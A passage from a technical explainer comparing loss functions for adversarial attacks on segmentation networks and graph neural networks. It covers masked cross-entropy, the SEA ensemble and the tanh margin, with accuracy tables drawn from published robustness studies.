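| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4% / 67.4% | 77.4% / 38.4% | 36.9% / 6.7% |
| SEA | 88.6% / 64.9% | 71.7% / 34.6% | 28.1% / 5.5% |

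At a budget of 4/255, the single attacks all leave about the same pixel accuracy. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy leaves 13.8 points less accuracy than SegPGD. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a large budget, the attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that it can then ignore them, while with a small budget, many stay close enough to become correct again. This would explain why the Jensen-Shannon loss, which keeps some weight on misclassified pixels, does better than masking at 4/255.

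But the optimisers also differ. SegPGD and CosPGD ran with a fixed step size, and the attack kept the image with the highest loss, which need not be the one with the most errors. The three new losses ran with APGD and a shrinking perturbation budget, with 30% of the steps at $2\epsilon$, 30% at $1.5\epsilon$ and 40% at $\epsilon$. In a separate test on the same network, this schedule beat both a constant budget and three restarts in almost every case, with the largest gain at 12/255. Masked cross-entropy also has its largest lead at 12/255, so the schedule probably accounts for part of that lead. The comparison has no results for plain cross-entropy, so the effect of the mask itself can't be isolated.

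SEA uses 900 steps in total, three times as many as each single attack, but extra steps alone seem to add little. Raising SEA's steps per loss from 300 to 500 lowered both scores by only about 0.1 points. Using different losses therefore still helps when there are many predictions.

Combining their results is harder than in ordinary classification, though. An attacker can submit only one version of each image, so SEA can't add together the pixels misclassified under three different perturbations. For pixel accuracy, it takes the most damaging perturbation for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others, so SEA searches for a good combination by changing one image's choice at a time.

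### Choosing which nodes to attack

In a graph attack, the perturbation budget often limits how many edges the attacker can add or remove. An edge change used on a node that the model already misclassifies can't be used on another node. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, attacked the PubMed citation graph by changing 1% of its edges, and found that using cross-entropy as the loss put much of the budget into nodes that the model had already misclassified. In some runs on other graphs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost completely while cross-entropy kept rising.

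They set two conditions for a better surrogate loss:

- Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is zero once the node is wrong.
- Among correctly classified nodes, the derivative is strongest for those closest to the decision boundary.

A loss that meets both conditions provably causes the largest possible number of errors under two simplifying assumptions. These are that attacks on different nodes don't affect each other, and that the number of edge changes needed to flip a node's prediction depends only on its margin (the true class's lead) and grows with it. The attack then does best by targeting the nodes that need the fewest edge changes first, and a loss that meets both conditions targets them in that order.

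Cross-entropy fails the first condition. A margin capped at zero, which many graph papers call the CW loss, meets the first but fails the second because it gives every correctly classified node the same weight. In the worst case, an attack using this loss could use its whole budget on nodes classified with high confidence without changing any prediction.

Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions with two classes, but not always with more. A node with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) gets a weight of 0.60, while one with (0.51, 0.49, 0) gets only 0.49, although the second is much closer to being misclassified.

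The next table shows accuracy on Cora ML, a citation graph with about 2,800 nodes, after attacks that added or removed edges, with the total number of changes limited to 10% of the graph's original edge count. The model is a standard graph convolutional network with 82.7% accuracy before the attack. The greedy attack flips the edges with the largest gradients, while PGD gives each possible flip a probability and gradually adjusts those probabilities.

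| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Margin | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Margin capped at zero | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Masked cross-entropy increases the damage done by the greedy attack from 9.1 to 18.6 points, but it is weaker than plain cross-entropy under PGD. Geisler and colleagues attribute the weaker result to how PGD stays within the budget, which is by subtracting the same amount from all the flip probabilities after each gradient update. Once a node is misclassified, the mask removes the gradient that supported its edge flips, so their probabilities shrink until the node is classified correctly again. The node can then alternate between correct and incorrect for the rest of the attack.

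The tanh margin relaxes the first condition to prevent this. Its gradient is strongest at the boundary and fades on both sides without reaching zero. If the budget correction moves a misclassified node back towards the boundary, the node's weight rises again before its prediction changes.

The advantage is largest when the budget is small. Under PGD, the tanh margin did about 2.5 times as much damage as cross-entropy at a budget of 1%, 1.5 times as much at 10% and 1.4 times as much at 25%. With a larger budget, an attack can waste some edge changes and still reach many of the vulnerable nodes.

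The tanh margin's advantage didn't extend to every model. Geisler and colleagues also applied perturbations they had computed on the standard network to other networks. On three networks designed to resist attacks, accuracy at the 10% budget was 0.7 to 1.3 points lower under the PGD perturbations from cross-entropy than under those from the tanh margin. These were transferred attacks, so they don't show which loss would be stronger with white-box access to the defended networks.

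### Where the usual advice reverses

The margin's sign reliably shows whether an attack succeeded only for a single prediction, because in a sum of margins one very wrong prediction can outweigh several correct ones. The margin also gives every prediction the same weight, so it doesn't direct the attack towards those that are easiest to change. On Cora ML, the margin loss was stronger than cross-entropy in the greedy attack but weaker under PGD.

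When one perturbation must change many predictions, it helps if the gradient shrinks as an error becomes more confident. An attack on one image doesn't need this because it can stop at the first error. With two classes, the gradients of squared error and the probability margin both shrink this way. In the three-pixel example, squared error gives A, B and C weights of 0.069, 0.355 and 0.001, and the probability margin gives 0.035, 0.470 and 0.035. Both would move the shared input value in the right direction, but the comparisons above include neither loss, so this advantage is untested. Squared error gives C very little weight, which could make confidently correct pixels hard to turn into errors.

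The case for using different losses in attack and training still applies here. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. A loss that ignores confident errors helps an attacker cause new errors, but training must correct the confident ones, and cross-entropy gives them the largest gradients.
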